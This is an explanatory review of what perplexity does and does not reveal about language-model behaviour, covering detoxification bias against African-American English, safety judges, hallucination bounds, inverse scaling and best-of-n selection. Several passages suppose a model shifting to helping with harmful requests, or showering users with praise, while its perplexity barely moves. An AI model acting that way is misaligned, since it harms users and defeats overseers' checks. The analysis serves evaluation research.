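Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem in GPT-2 with other methods. To compare the two dialects, they used pairs of tweets with the same content, so topic cannot explain the result. They also collected non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". One method, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations as it generates text, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

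Stronger detoxification made the gap much wider. Another method, GeDi, combines the model's probabilities with those of a second model trained on toxicity data, and a single setting controls its strength. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. At the highest strength compared, it was almost 400 times as high. That setting is extreme, but GeDi's default was even stronger. The default produced nearly infinite perplexities, so the researchers used a much weaker setting for their main comparison.

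A gap in perplexity need not matter to users, so Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse when the prompt was in African-American English, especially at staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with White-aligned ones. The higher perplexity therefore coincided with worse writing for people who use the dialect.

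Both papers trace the problem to the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English tend to misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so the names of these groups appear unusually often in text labelled toxic. A classifier trained on such labels therefore gives high scores to harmless text that uses the dialect or names these groups. In Welbl's test, Perspective API gave a toxicity score above 0.5 to 27.9 percent of the African-American English tweets, compared with 15.4 percent of the White-aligned ones. A filter based on these scores removes much of the text the language model could have learned the dialect from.

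Here perplexity exposed a side effect that the toxicity scores alone would have hidden. It can't rule out such an effect, however. Suppose a developer leaves the model alone and filters what it writes. The system generates a complete text x, accepts it with probability c(x), and tries again if it rejects it. If the original model generates x with probability p(x), the filtered system produces it with probability

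q(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If c(x) is never below some small value ε, then q(x) is at least ε p(x), because Z is at most 1. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives a limit on the damage that the loss can show:

loss per token with filter ≤ loss per token without filter + (−ln ε)/n

If a filter rejects 999 of every 1,000 texts that mention a woman, the system will almost never write about women. Yet on 500-token texts about them, its loss can rise by at most 6.9/500, or 0.014 nats per token, and its perplexity by about 1.4 percent. Welbl and colleagues, who prove this limit, conclude that a large difference in loss between groups can demonstrate bias, but a small one does not show that bias is low.

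### When the model's own writing falls apart

Output perplexity became a more common check as researchers began to judge models by their free-form replies. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows why this check is useful. The researchers took four small models that had already been tuned and fine-tuned them further on five harmless datasets. Two of the datasets require extremely short answers. ARC contains school science questions answered with a letter, and BoolQ contains questions answered with "True" or "False". After each pass through the training data, the researchers asked the models 1,840 harmful or unsafe questions. They used Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to detect unsafe content, to judge the replies, and GPT-2 to measure their perplexity.

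Some models kept giving one-word or one-letter answers to everything. For example, a Llama model fine-tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE" to a user who asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder. These incoherent replies gave no harmful help, but Llama Guard marked many of them as unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training.

The table shows the results on ARC. For ordinary fine-tuning, it uses the version of each model with the highest accuracy. The last column shows results for SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the changes from fine-tuning to preserve a model's safety training. These results come from the version with the lowest rate of unsafe verdicts.

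| Model | ARC accuracy, before → after | Judged unsafe, before → after | Judged unsafe, with SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 19.3% → 68.6% | 9.4% → 10.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.4% → 85.6% | 5.1% → 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% | 18.3% |

The perplexity scores make it doubtful that training on a few thousand science questions made the larger Qwen model five times as dangerous, even though its safety scores suggest this. Among versions of the smaller Qwen model, the rate of unsafe verdicts rose with output perplexity. When the researchers read the high-perplexity replies, they found that the models had overfitted to the answer format.

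The same doubt applies to the apparent benefit of SafeLoRA. In the Llama models, SafeLoRA also made the replies more coherent, so its lower rate of unsafe verdicts may be partly because the judge could assess the replies properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend that researchers always measure the perplexity of replies alongside their safety.

A broken model can look either safer or more dangerous, depending partly on the judge. In tests by Shaik and colleagues, a harmful reply scores 0, an ambiguous one 0.5 and a safe one 1. A model that produced only irrelevant text could score 0.5, which is better than a model that refused 40 percent of harmful requests and fully complied with the rest. This matters for small models because so many of their replies are judged ambiguous. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4o judged 55 percent of the replies from 16 models to be ambiguous.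 Depending on how ambiguous replies were counted, a model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of 7.4 places. On a simpler test with only 6 percent ambiguous verdicts, the average difference was less than one place.

Prompts that led to higher output perplexity tended to get more ambiguous verdicts. This is only a correlation, and ambiguous verdicts were also more common when replies were longer or less related to the prompt. But it supports the view that some safety scores partly measure whether a model can write a clear answer.

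High output perplexity was a useful warning in these cases, but Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, describe damage that output perplexity can miss. They tested prompting, fine-tuning and three methods that shift activations, including inference-time intervention, on the base and tuned versions of four models. In the main experiment, they tried to make a model write about a given concept, such as carrots. A large language model rated the fluency of each continuation from 0 to 2, and its ratings matched human ratings about 85 percent of the time in a sample. They measured perplexity with a second model, OLMo2-13B.

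Across the combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. The paper's examples show how this can happen.

| Text | Output perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.29 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 |
| A factual sentence about London | 14.41 |
| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 |
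| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The repetitive text has the lowest perplexity because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. The question about the carrot is grammatical, but it is short and puts an ordinary word in an odd place. When methods that shift activations succeeded in making a base model write about the concept, the text was often repetitive. Fine-tuning tended to produce more elaborate sentences, which were fluent but had higher perplexity. A researcher who took low perplexity as proof of fluency could therefore prefer the model that repeats itself.

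The results of Vishnubhotla and Macocco are compatible because the models broke in different ways. Stray letters and single words are hard to predict, so they raise output perplexity, while repetitive loops lower it. It makes sense to compare the perplexity of the modified model's outputs with that of the unmodified model's outputs on the same prompts, and to treat a large change in either direction as a warning. Even then, a short answer can have high perplexity because the scoring model has almost no context, whether the answer is a sensible "No" or a stray letter.

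Macocco and colleagues found that a much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, tracked fluency better than perplexity did, with a correlation of 0.81. The ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. It detects repetitive loops well, but it would have missed the failures on ARC and BoolQ, because a one-word answer has a ratio of 1, the highest possible. A study that reports both measures is more likely to catch both kinds of damage, though the researchers still need to read some of the replies.

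## Would a perfect predictor of text be helpful and harmless?

A perfect predictor would write as people write, and people make mistakes, insult each other and send fraudulent emails. Given the first half of a scam email, it would write a convincing second half. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text, since any mismatch adds KL divergence to the loss. On a corpus that contains insults, a model that avoids insults therefore has a higher perplexity than the best predictor.

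### What good behaviour costs in perplexity

Suppose that 30 percent of the replies in a corpus are abusive, and that nothing in the preceding text shows which ones. If a model gives abusive replies a probability of q, its expected loss on the choice between abuse and civility is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.3/q + 0.7/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.3, so the best predictor is abusive exactly as often as the corpus.

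| Probability of an abusive reply | Loss on the choice (nats) | Perplexity on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.389 | 4.01 |
| 10% | 0.765 | 2.15 |
| 30% | 0.611 | 1.84 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 2.00 |
| 85% | 1.377 | 3.96 |

The model that is abusive 1 percent of the time behaves much better than the best predictor, but its perplexity is more than twice as high. It also scores slightly worse than a model that is abusive 85 percent of the time. A perplexity of about 4 shows that a model's rate of abuse is far from the corpus's, but not whether it is higher or lower.

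A developer could always choose the likelier kind of reply instead of sampling replies in proportion to their probabilities, which would remove the abuse in this example. But if 60 percent of the replies in the corpus were abusive, the same rule would make every reply abusive.

OpenAI's researchers built InstructGPT, a tuned version of the base model GPT-3, to address this mismatch. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the objective of predicting the next token on a web page "misaligned" because it differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They argue that making a model bigger therefore doesn't inherently make it better at doing what the user wants. Even with this objective, a base model could still be helpful much of the time, since people write a great deal of helpful text.

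### Why a good predictor makes things up

A model can state falsehoods even if everything in its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. The paper applies this idea to statements rather than tokens. Roughly, statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability must appear in natural text about that often.

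The theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, that can't be worked out from a rule. It relies on the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If each training document were removed in turn, only these facts would be missing from the remaining documents. The share of documents containing such facts therefore estimates how often a new document will contain a fact the model has never seen. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics.

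If a fifth of new documents contain unseen facts, then about a fifth of a calibrated model's statements must also be new. But the model can't know which new statements are true, and false ones are far more numerous: each person has one birthday and 364 other dates that could be mistaken for it. Nearly all of the new statements will therefore be false. With a probability of at least 99 percent over the choice of training text,

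hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents.

The proof assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging source, contain no falsehoods and state at most one such fact each. These conditions are more favourable than real ones, so Kalai and Vempala expect real models to hallucinate more. This bound also assumes that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version without this assumption becomes vacuous when the training set is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

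Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They turn a language model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The classifier's test set is half valid text and half random errors. In the version without prompts, with |V| as the number of valid statements,

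error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

When no pattern separates valid statements from errors, the classifier often fails, so the model must often generate errors. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. Let A be the set of statements above the threshold, m(A) their total probability under the model, and p(A) their total probability under the training distribution. δ is the absolute difference between m(A) and p(A).

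The link to perplexity is that ordinary training makes δ small. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every statement in A by s, and then rescale all probabilities so that they sum to 1. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

L(s) = −p(A) ln s + ln(s × m(A) + 1 − m(A))

The slope of the loss at s = 1 is m(A) − p(A). If the slope is not zero, the model could lower its loss by making the statements in A slightly more or less likely. A model that can make this adjustment and has reached a local minimum of the loss therefore has δ = 0.

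As a rule of thumb, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model will get at least 20 percent wrong. The exact bound is lower. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is 18 percent with 100 million training examples and 7.7 percent with one million. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the bound can't be raised much.

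However, the theorem applies to models that learn from limited data, not to a perfect predictor. If the text contained no errors and the model matched its distribution exactly, the model would never state a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but note that such a model would need a prohibitive amount of training data. A perfect predictor of real text would repeat people's errors without adding any of its own.

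Developers can also give up calibration. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates, although it is a very poor model of text. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They see no statistical reason for models to make arithmetic mistakes or to invent references to well-known publications, which usually appear many times in the training text. GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits their account.

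Later results support the view that hallucination depends on how developers train and use a model. *TruthRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make two small tuned models more truthful. On questions that almost no method could answer correctly, its models hallucinated very little, while models trained in other ways hallucinated heavily. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, reports nearly perfect scores when models can use tools.

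The wrong kind of further training can preserve the habit of guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability c then expects

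c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if c is greater than t, so guessing below the threshold no longer pays.

The bound is also hard to use for forecasting. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations confirm that more novelty in the training set leads to more hallucination. But *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the size of the effect varied widely with the model and the data. Computing miscalibration also requires the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown outside a simulation.

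### Popular misconceptions and inverse scaling

A better predictor should also be better at repeating errors in its training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, distinguish between falsehoods that a model produces because it has learned too little and "imitative falsehoods", which are likely in the training text. GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123 (which is 152,643) is an example of the first kind. The claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is imitative, because people often say it. Larger models have lower perplexity, so they should make fewer mistakes of the first kind but repeat more misconceptions. Researchers use the term inverse scaling for tasks on which larger models do worse.

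Lin and colleagues tested whether language models answer questions truthfully, using a set of 817 questions. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt encouraging truthfulness, gave true answers to 58 percent of them, compared with 94 percent for a person. In another family of models, the largest was 17 percent less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied "You smash a mirror", while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

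As the mirror question shows, part of the trend comes from the scoring, because irrelevant or evasive answers count as truthful and the larger models gave more informative answers. The researchers also discarded questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, leaving 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them. The filtering could have exaggerated GPT-3's weakness, but the trend was similar in the other model family, which they hadn't used to select questions. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. So the misconceptions, rather than the form of the questions, probably caused much of the decline.

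The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, looked for more such tasks. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winners from 99 submissions in *Inverse Scaling*. They attribute only one, Modus Tollens, to imitation of undesirable patterns in the training text. In a typical item, the premises are that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that he has no dog. The model must judge whether it follows that he has no pet. The conclusion is valid, but people often get this kind of inference wrong, and larger models did too. However, the correct answer to every item was "Yes", so a general tendency to answer "No" would produce the same result.

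The other winners had different suspected causes. In four, memorised text seemed to override the instructions, and in another four, models seemed to solve an easier problem than the one given. The last two used correct but misleading examples. Inverse scaling shows that better prediction does not guarantee better performance, but it does not always come from models copying human faults.

Larger models soon reversed many of the trends. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models, the largest of which took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as the models grew, and on one it rose throughout. The table shows five of the tasks, along with GPT-4 results that McKenzie and colleagues later received.

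| Task | Typical error of large models in the contest | PaLM, as size increased | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus Tollens | Rejects a valid inference | Fell, then rose | Nearly perfect |
| Memo Trap | Completes a famous quote when told to end it differently | Fell, then rose slightly | Below chance |
| Into the Unknown | Chooses information that the prompt already contains | Fell | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Continues a pattern when told to break it | Fell | Mixed |
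| Repetitive Algebra | Copies an answer from an earlier example | Rose | Nearly perfect |

Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do an easier, distracting task, and that larger ones can ignore it and do the real task. They did not test this explanation. A U-shaped curve also does not mean that a model has solved the task, since PaLM's largest version often did no better than its smallest. GPT-4 scored below every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, which counts especially against the idea that size solves everything.

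Later models also improved on TruthfulQA. InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 70 percent of the questions truthfully. A language model judged these answers and the prompt emphasised truthfulness, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 2021 results. The questions had also been public for years and could have been in the training data. The same model answered only 4 percent of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, so avoiding popular misconceptions is quite different from knowing many facts.

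Researchers still find inverse scaling in newer models, though it affects a minority of problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 3.9 to 11.3 percent of the problems in each benchmark, in models with up to 405 billion parameters. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer.

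### Steering a predictor with context

The strongest case for prediction is that a better predictor also makes better use of context. In real text, what comes earlier usually gives some clue about what will follow, although the example of the abusive replies assumed that it doesn't. Suppose that in one third of discussions 90 percent of the replies are abusive, and in the rest none are. The overall share is still 30 percent. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of discussion has a perplexity of 1.11 on the choice between an abusive reply and a civil one, compared with 1.84 for a model that uses only the overall share. The first model is also easier to control, because a developer can start every conversation like a civil discussion and get no abuse.

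The contest tasks provide some evidence that prediction had given the models abilities that the original prompts did not bring out. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, PaLM no longer showed inverse scaling on any of the four remaining tasks. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on three of them and stayed flat on the other. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size got almost all the Modus Tollens questions right.

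Steering a model with prompts has limits. Lin and colleagues found that changing the prompt strongly affected how often GPT-3 told the truth, but not how often its answers were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthfulness seems mainly to have made answers more evasive. Ouyang and colleagues found that human labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's responses to those of a same-sized GPT-3 model 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. The examples narrowed the gap but did not close it, since equally preferred models would each score 50 percent.

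A good predictor matches its context, whether that context is good or bad. In the example above, the model with the lower perplexity is abusive 90 percent of the time in a hostile discussion. McKenzie and colleagues discuss a similar result for Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results on clean prompts and on prompts with subtle bugs also grew. This is what we would expect from a predictor, because buggy code is often followed by more buggy code, but it doesn't help a user who wants the bugs fixed.

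### Training on more than prediction

Developers can also change what a model learns from its training text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary prediction with five other training objectives meant to keep models from producing toxic text, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide. Automatic tools scored each sentence or line of code in the training data.

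Filtering, the simplest alternative, discards documents with poor scores. Reward-weighted regression keeps them but multiplies each segment's contribution to the training objective by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β controls how strongly scores matter. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, and the model learns to predict both the markers and the text. Developers then put the "good" marker first when they use the model to generate text.

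If we score abuse as −1 and civility as 0, we can work out what each of these would ideally do with the corpus of abusive replies.

| Training objective | Abusive replies | Perplexity on the choice in the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 30% | 1.84 |
| Reward-weighted regression, β = 1 | 13.6% | 2.01 |
| Reward-weighted regression, β = 0.25 | 0.8% | 4.31 |
| Filtering | 0% | Infinite |
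| Conditional training, always with the "good" marker | 0% | Infinite |
| Conditional training, markers predicted by the model | 30% | 1.84 |

Conditional training is unusual because the same model can be either a perfect predictor or a perfectly civil writer. Predicting the marker before each reply contributes 0.611 nats of loss, and the marker then determines which kind of reply follows, so the total loss is the same as with ordinary prediction. The model still learns what abuse looks like but doesn't produce any after a "good" marker. Its perplexity depends on whether the test fixes the marker.

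In the experiments, the average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. To check general ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated the KL divergence from GPT-3 to each model, using 4,096 texts that GPT-3 had written. Because they used the same texts for every model, this ranks the models by their loss on GPT-3's writing. The measure is close to an ordinary perplexity test and has the same bias. The researchers point out that it favours models trained like GPT-3 and can make a harmless change look like damage, so they also ran ordinary benchmarks.

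Conditional training offered the best trade-off on toxicity and code style, and no other method beat it on both measures at once for personal information. It also did slightly better than ordinary training on LAMBADA, the test of prediction over long passages, but worse on a coding benchmark. Filtering reduced unwanted text well but increased KL divergence the most on two of the three tasks. Reward-weighted regression improved behaviour little and reduced ability considerably, so the calculation for an ideal model does not reliably predict what a real one will learn.

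Using conditional training from the start also helped. On personal information, it gave a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for a model that was trained normally on half the data and then fine-tuned on an equal amount. However, the models had only 124 million parameters. Automatic tools also defined what counted as good, so mistakes such as the bias of toxicity classifiers against African-American English could carry over into training. When another model searched for prompts that would provoke unwanted text, every model's score was still getting worse after ten rounds.

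## How can behaviour change while perplexity barely moves?

Perplexity averages over every token of a test text, but a model's behaviour can depend on a few tokens, or on many small differences that add up over a reply. A model can therefore start helping with crimes, or become much better at refusing to, while its perplexity changes by less than 1 percent.

### Rare contexts disappear in the average

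Suppose a test text has a million tokens and a model's average loss on it is 2 nats. A hundred of these tokens open the reply to a harmful request, and in the text every one of these replies declines. A developer then changes the model, and the probability it gives to declining at these points falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The loss on each of the 100 tokens rises from 0.010 to 4.605 nats, while the loss on all the others stays the same. The average rises by

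100 × (4.605 − 0.010) / 1,000,000 = 0.00046 nats

and perplexity goes from 7.389 to 7.392. The model used to decline 99 percent of these requests and now declines 1 percent.

A rise of 0.05 percent is too small to serve as a warning, because testing on a different million tokens would usually change perplexity more. If the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the average losses on two such texts typically differ by about 0.003 nats. That changes perplexity by about 0.3 percent, six times as much. Perplexity would rise by 1 percent only if about 2,200 of the million tokens opened such replies. A general test set of web pages, books and code may contain none, in which case perplexity would not change.

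The test also doesn't measure what the model would write next. Even if the model predicts the opening of a refusal badly, the test supplies that opening, so the model can predict the rest well. In use, the model would continue from its own opening and might write a page of instructions, which the perplexity test would not score.

Ordinary training lowers the same average, so averaging weakens training in the same way. Veličković and colleagues, whose copying task produced wrong answers with almost perfect perplexity, also studied the gradient, which training uses to adjust the parameters. They prove that if the loss on the correctly copied string goes to zero as the string gets longer, the gradient on the wrongly copied one also goes to zero. More training of the same kind would then do little to correct the mistake.

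### Small differences add up over a reply

Copying also shows how small changes in the probability of each bit compound over a long string. A model that gives each correct bit a probability of 0.9999 will, when sampled, copy a 500-bit string perfectly 95 percent of the time. If that probability drops to 0.999, the model succeeds only 61 percent of the time, yet its perplexity on the string rises only from 1.0001 to 1.001.

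For ordinary text, KL divergence measures how small differences between models accumulate. The divergence between two models over a whole reply is the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over the replies that the first model writes. If an original and a changed model differ by 0.01 nats per token, they differ by 5 nats over 500 tokens, but the changed model's perplexity on text written by the original is only 1 percent higher than the original's.

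Pinsker's inequality limits how much behaviour can change for a given divergence. For any event, such as "the reply contains harmful advice", the probabilities under the two models differ by at most

√(KL / 2)

For a single token with a divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is 7 percentage points. After 200 such tokens, the divergence totals 2 nats and the limit reaches 100 points. At 5 nats the formula gives 158 points, which excludes no possible change. A divergence of that size is enough for the share of requests that a model declines to fall from 99 to 0.6 percent.

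The change can also be spread evenly over the reply. Suppose that at every position the original model has a 1 percent chance of writing a word of praise for the user, and the changed model has a 3.1 percent chance. This raises the average loss on the original model's text by just under 0.01 nats per token, or about 5 nats over a 500-token reply. A reply of that length contains about 5 words of praise on average from the original model and about 16 from the changed one, a difference most users would notice. But a different habit of punctuation could also produce a 5-nat divergence, so a large divergence allows for an important change in behaviour but does not prove one.

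*The Imitation Game* (2026) gives a real example from reinforcement learning, in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded for correct answers to reasoning problems. The smoothed KL divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.004, while the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.61 to 0.81. The divergence is presumably an average per token, because if it covered whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the rise in average reward on the same problems to 0.045. Responses had grown to about 1,330 tokens by the end of training, so a divergence of 0.004 per token would add up to about 5.3 nats per response.

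### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to the same prompt, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. We can calculate the changes in behaviour and perplexity exactly if the scores are continuous and no two answers tie.

Let u be the probability that a random answer from the model scores lower than a given answer x. For an ordinary sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below some value u only if all n samples do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating this gives a density of n uⁿ⁻¹, so selection changes the probability of x from p(x) to

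q(x) = p(x) × n uⁿ⁻¹

The chosen answer beats a fresh sample with probability u, and averaging u over the chosen answers gives

∫₀¹ u × n uⁿ⁻¹ du = n / (n + 1)

With n = 4, the chosen answer wins 80 percent of the time. For the KL divergence we need the average of ln u, which is −1/n over chosen answers and −1 over ordinary ones:

KL(q‖p) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

KL(p‖q) = n − 1 − ln n

With n = 4, these are 0.64 and 1.61 nats for the whole answer. If answers are 200 tokens long, dividing each value by 200 and taking the exponential gives the ratio of the two systems' perplexities. The original model's perplexity is 0.3 percent higher than that of the system with selection on the chosen answers, and 0.8 percent lower on the original model's ordinary answers.

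| Answers sampled (n) | Chosen answer beats a fresh sample | Perplexity gap on chosen answers | Perplexity gap on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 0.9% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 1.6% | 34% |

At n = 16 the effect becomes visible, but only on ordinary answers. Half of these score below the median, and the system with selection predicts them badly because it produces a below-median answer only once in 65,536 times. On the chosen answers, the gap is still below 1 percent.

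Neither column gives perplexity on human text, which depends on how the scoring program would rate human answers. If it rated every human answer above anything the model could write, selection with n = 4 would lower the loss by ln 4 nats per answer, and perplexity on 200-token answers would fall by 0.7 percent. That is the largest possible improvement, but low-scoring human answers could raise perplexity by much more. These changes apply to the whole system, or to a model trained to imitate it perfectly. If the selection is just a program that runs after the model, the model's own perplexity does not change.

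The divergence also doesn't depend on how the scoring program ranks the answers. Suppose a quarter of a model's answers to some request are harmful, and the program chooses the highest-ranked of four. If it ranks harmful answers last, the chosen answer is harmful only when all four are, which happens 0.4 percent of the time. If it ranks them first, the chosen answer is harmful 68 percent of the time. Both systems have exactly the same KL divergence from the original model.

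Real scores can tie, and the formulas then overstate the divergence, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists both formulas as upper bounds. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the gap between formula and true value grows without limit. The exact value in that example is ln 2 minus the entropy of an event with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is the divergence for a model with just two equally likely answers. However large n becomes, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, because selection can at most pick the better answer every time.

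### Which tokens does tuning change?

The calculations so far show what could happen. To see where real models differ, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their tuned versions one token at a time in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the tuned model reply to a request, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the reply so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model chose.

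Over 1,000 requests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat ranked the same token first at 77.7 percent of positions. The tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2 percent of positions. For three pairs of models of this size, the paper reports that 5 to 7 percent of the tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three.

Many of those tokens, such as "Hello", "Thank" and "However", set the tone or structure of a reply. Others, such as "sorry" and "cannot", belong to refusals and warnings. The words that carried the facts mostly stayed the same. In the paper's example, the answer to the user's question was "Chihuahua", which the base model ranked first once it had read the polite opening. The two models also agreed more as the reply went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the knowledge and that tuning mainly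 teaches it the style of an assistant.

The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. The base model always reads the tuned model's reply so far, so the comparison shows how it would continue a good answer, not how it would answer alone. A refusal may also differ from compliance mainly in its first few words, so a "stylistic" token can decide whether the user gets harmful instructions. And the two models' top choices differ at more than one position in five, so tuning of this kind could easily move perplexity, even if the most important differences sit at fewer positions.

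*The Imitation Game* repeats the measurement on mathematics and reasoning tasks, for one model trained on demonstrations and another trained with rewards.

| Tuning | Base model's top choice | Second or third choice | Lower choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Demonstrations (*The Imitation Game*) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Rewards (*The Imitation Game*) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

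The model trained with rewards stayed much closer to the base model than the one trained on demonstrations did, yet its accuracy on the paper's own benchmark improved more during training, by 9.8 percentage points compared with 3.3.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, saw the same contrast in versions of Qwen3-14B trained only on mathematics, with either rewards or demonstrations. On a mathematics benchmark, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.084 for the reward-trained model and 0.372 for the demonstration-trained model. On a test of following instructions, it was 0.019 and 0.283. When asked for a resignation email, the reward-trained model wrote a reply in which 14 tokens had a different rank in the base model. The demonstration-trained model's reply had 158 such tokens, including many instances of "Wait" and "Hmm". The reward-trained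 model also did better outside mathematics, so the larger divergence did not bring better behaviour.

Models that write out long chains of reasoning only partly follow the earlier pattern. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with much smaller models from the same family. When the smaller model had no reasoning training, the share of positions where the two models' top choices differed fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose back to about 0.3 and stayed there. A small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout, so the difference in size does not explain this. The disagreements clustered at the starts of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively".

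None of these comparisons shows that the changed tokens cause the change in behaviour. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) tested this by swapping tokens between a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning (SimpleRL and DAPO). The team first measured how far each trained version's predictions diverged from the base model's, and found the divergence was close to zero at more than 98 percent of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 percent for DAPO.

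The researchers then let the base model write solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two diverged strongly. They also did the reverse, putting the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. The table shows the average number of tokens per solution they had to replace to reach the other model's accuracy. The counts leave out cases where both models chose the same token.

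| Training and test | Accuracy, base → trained | Trained model's tokens needed to match its accuracy | Base model's tokens needed to remove the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% → 25.5% | 38 (3.9%) | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% → 12.7% | 13 (1.5%) | 31 (4.7%) |
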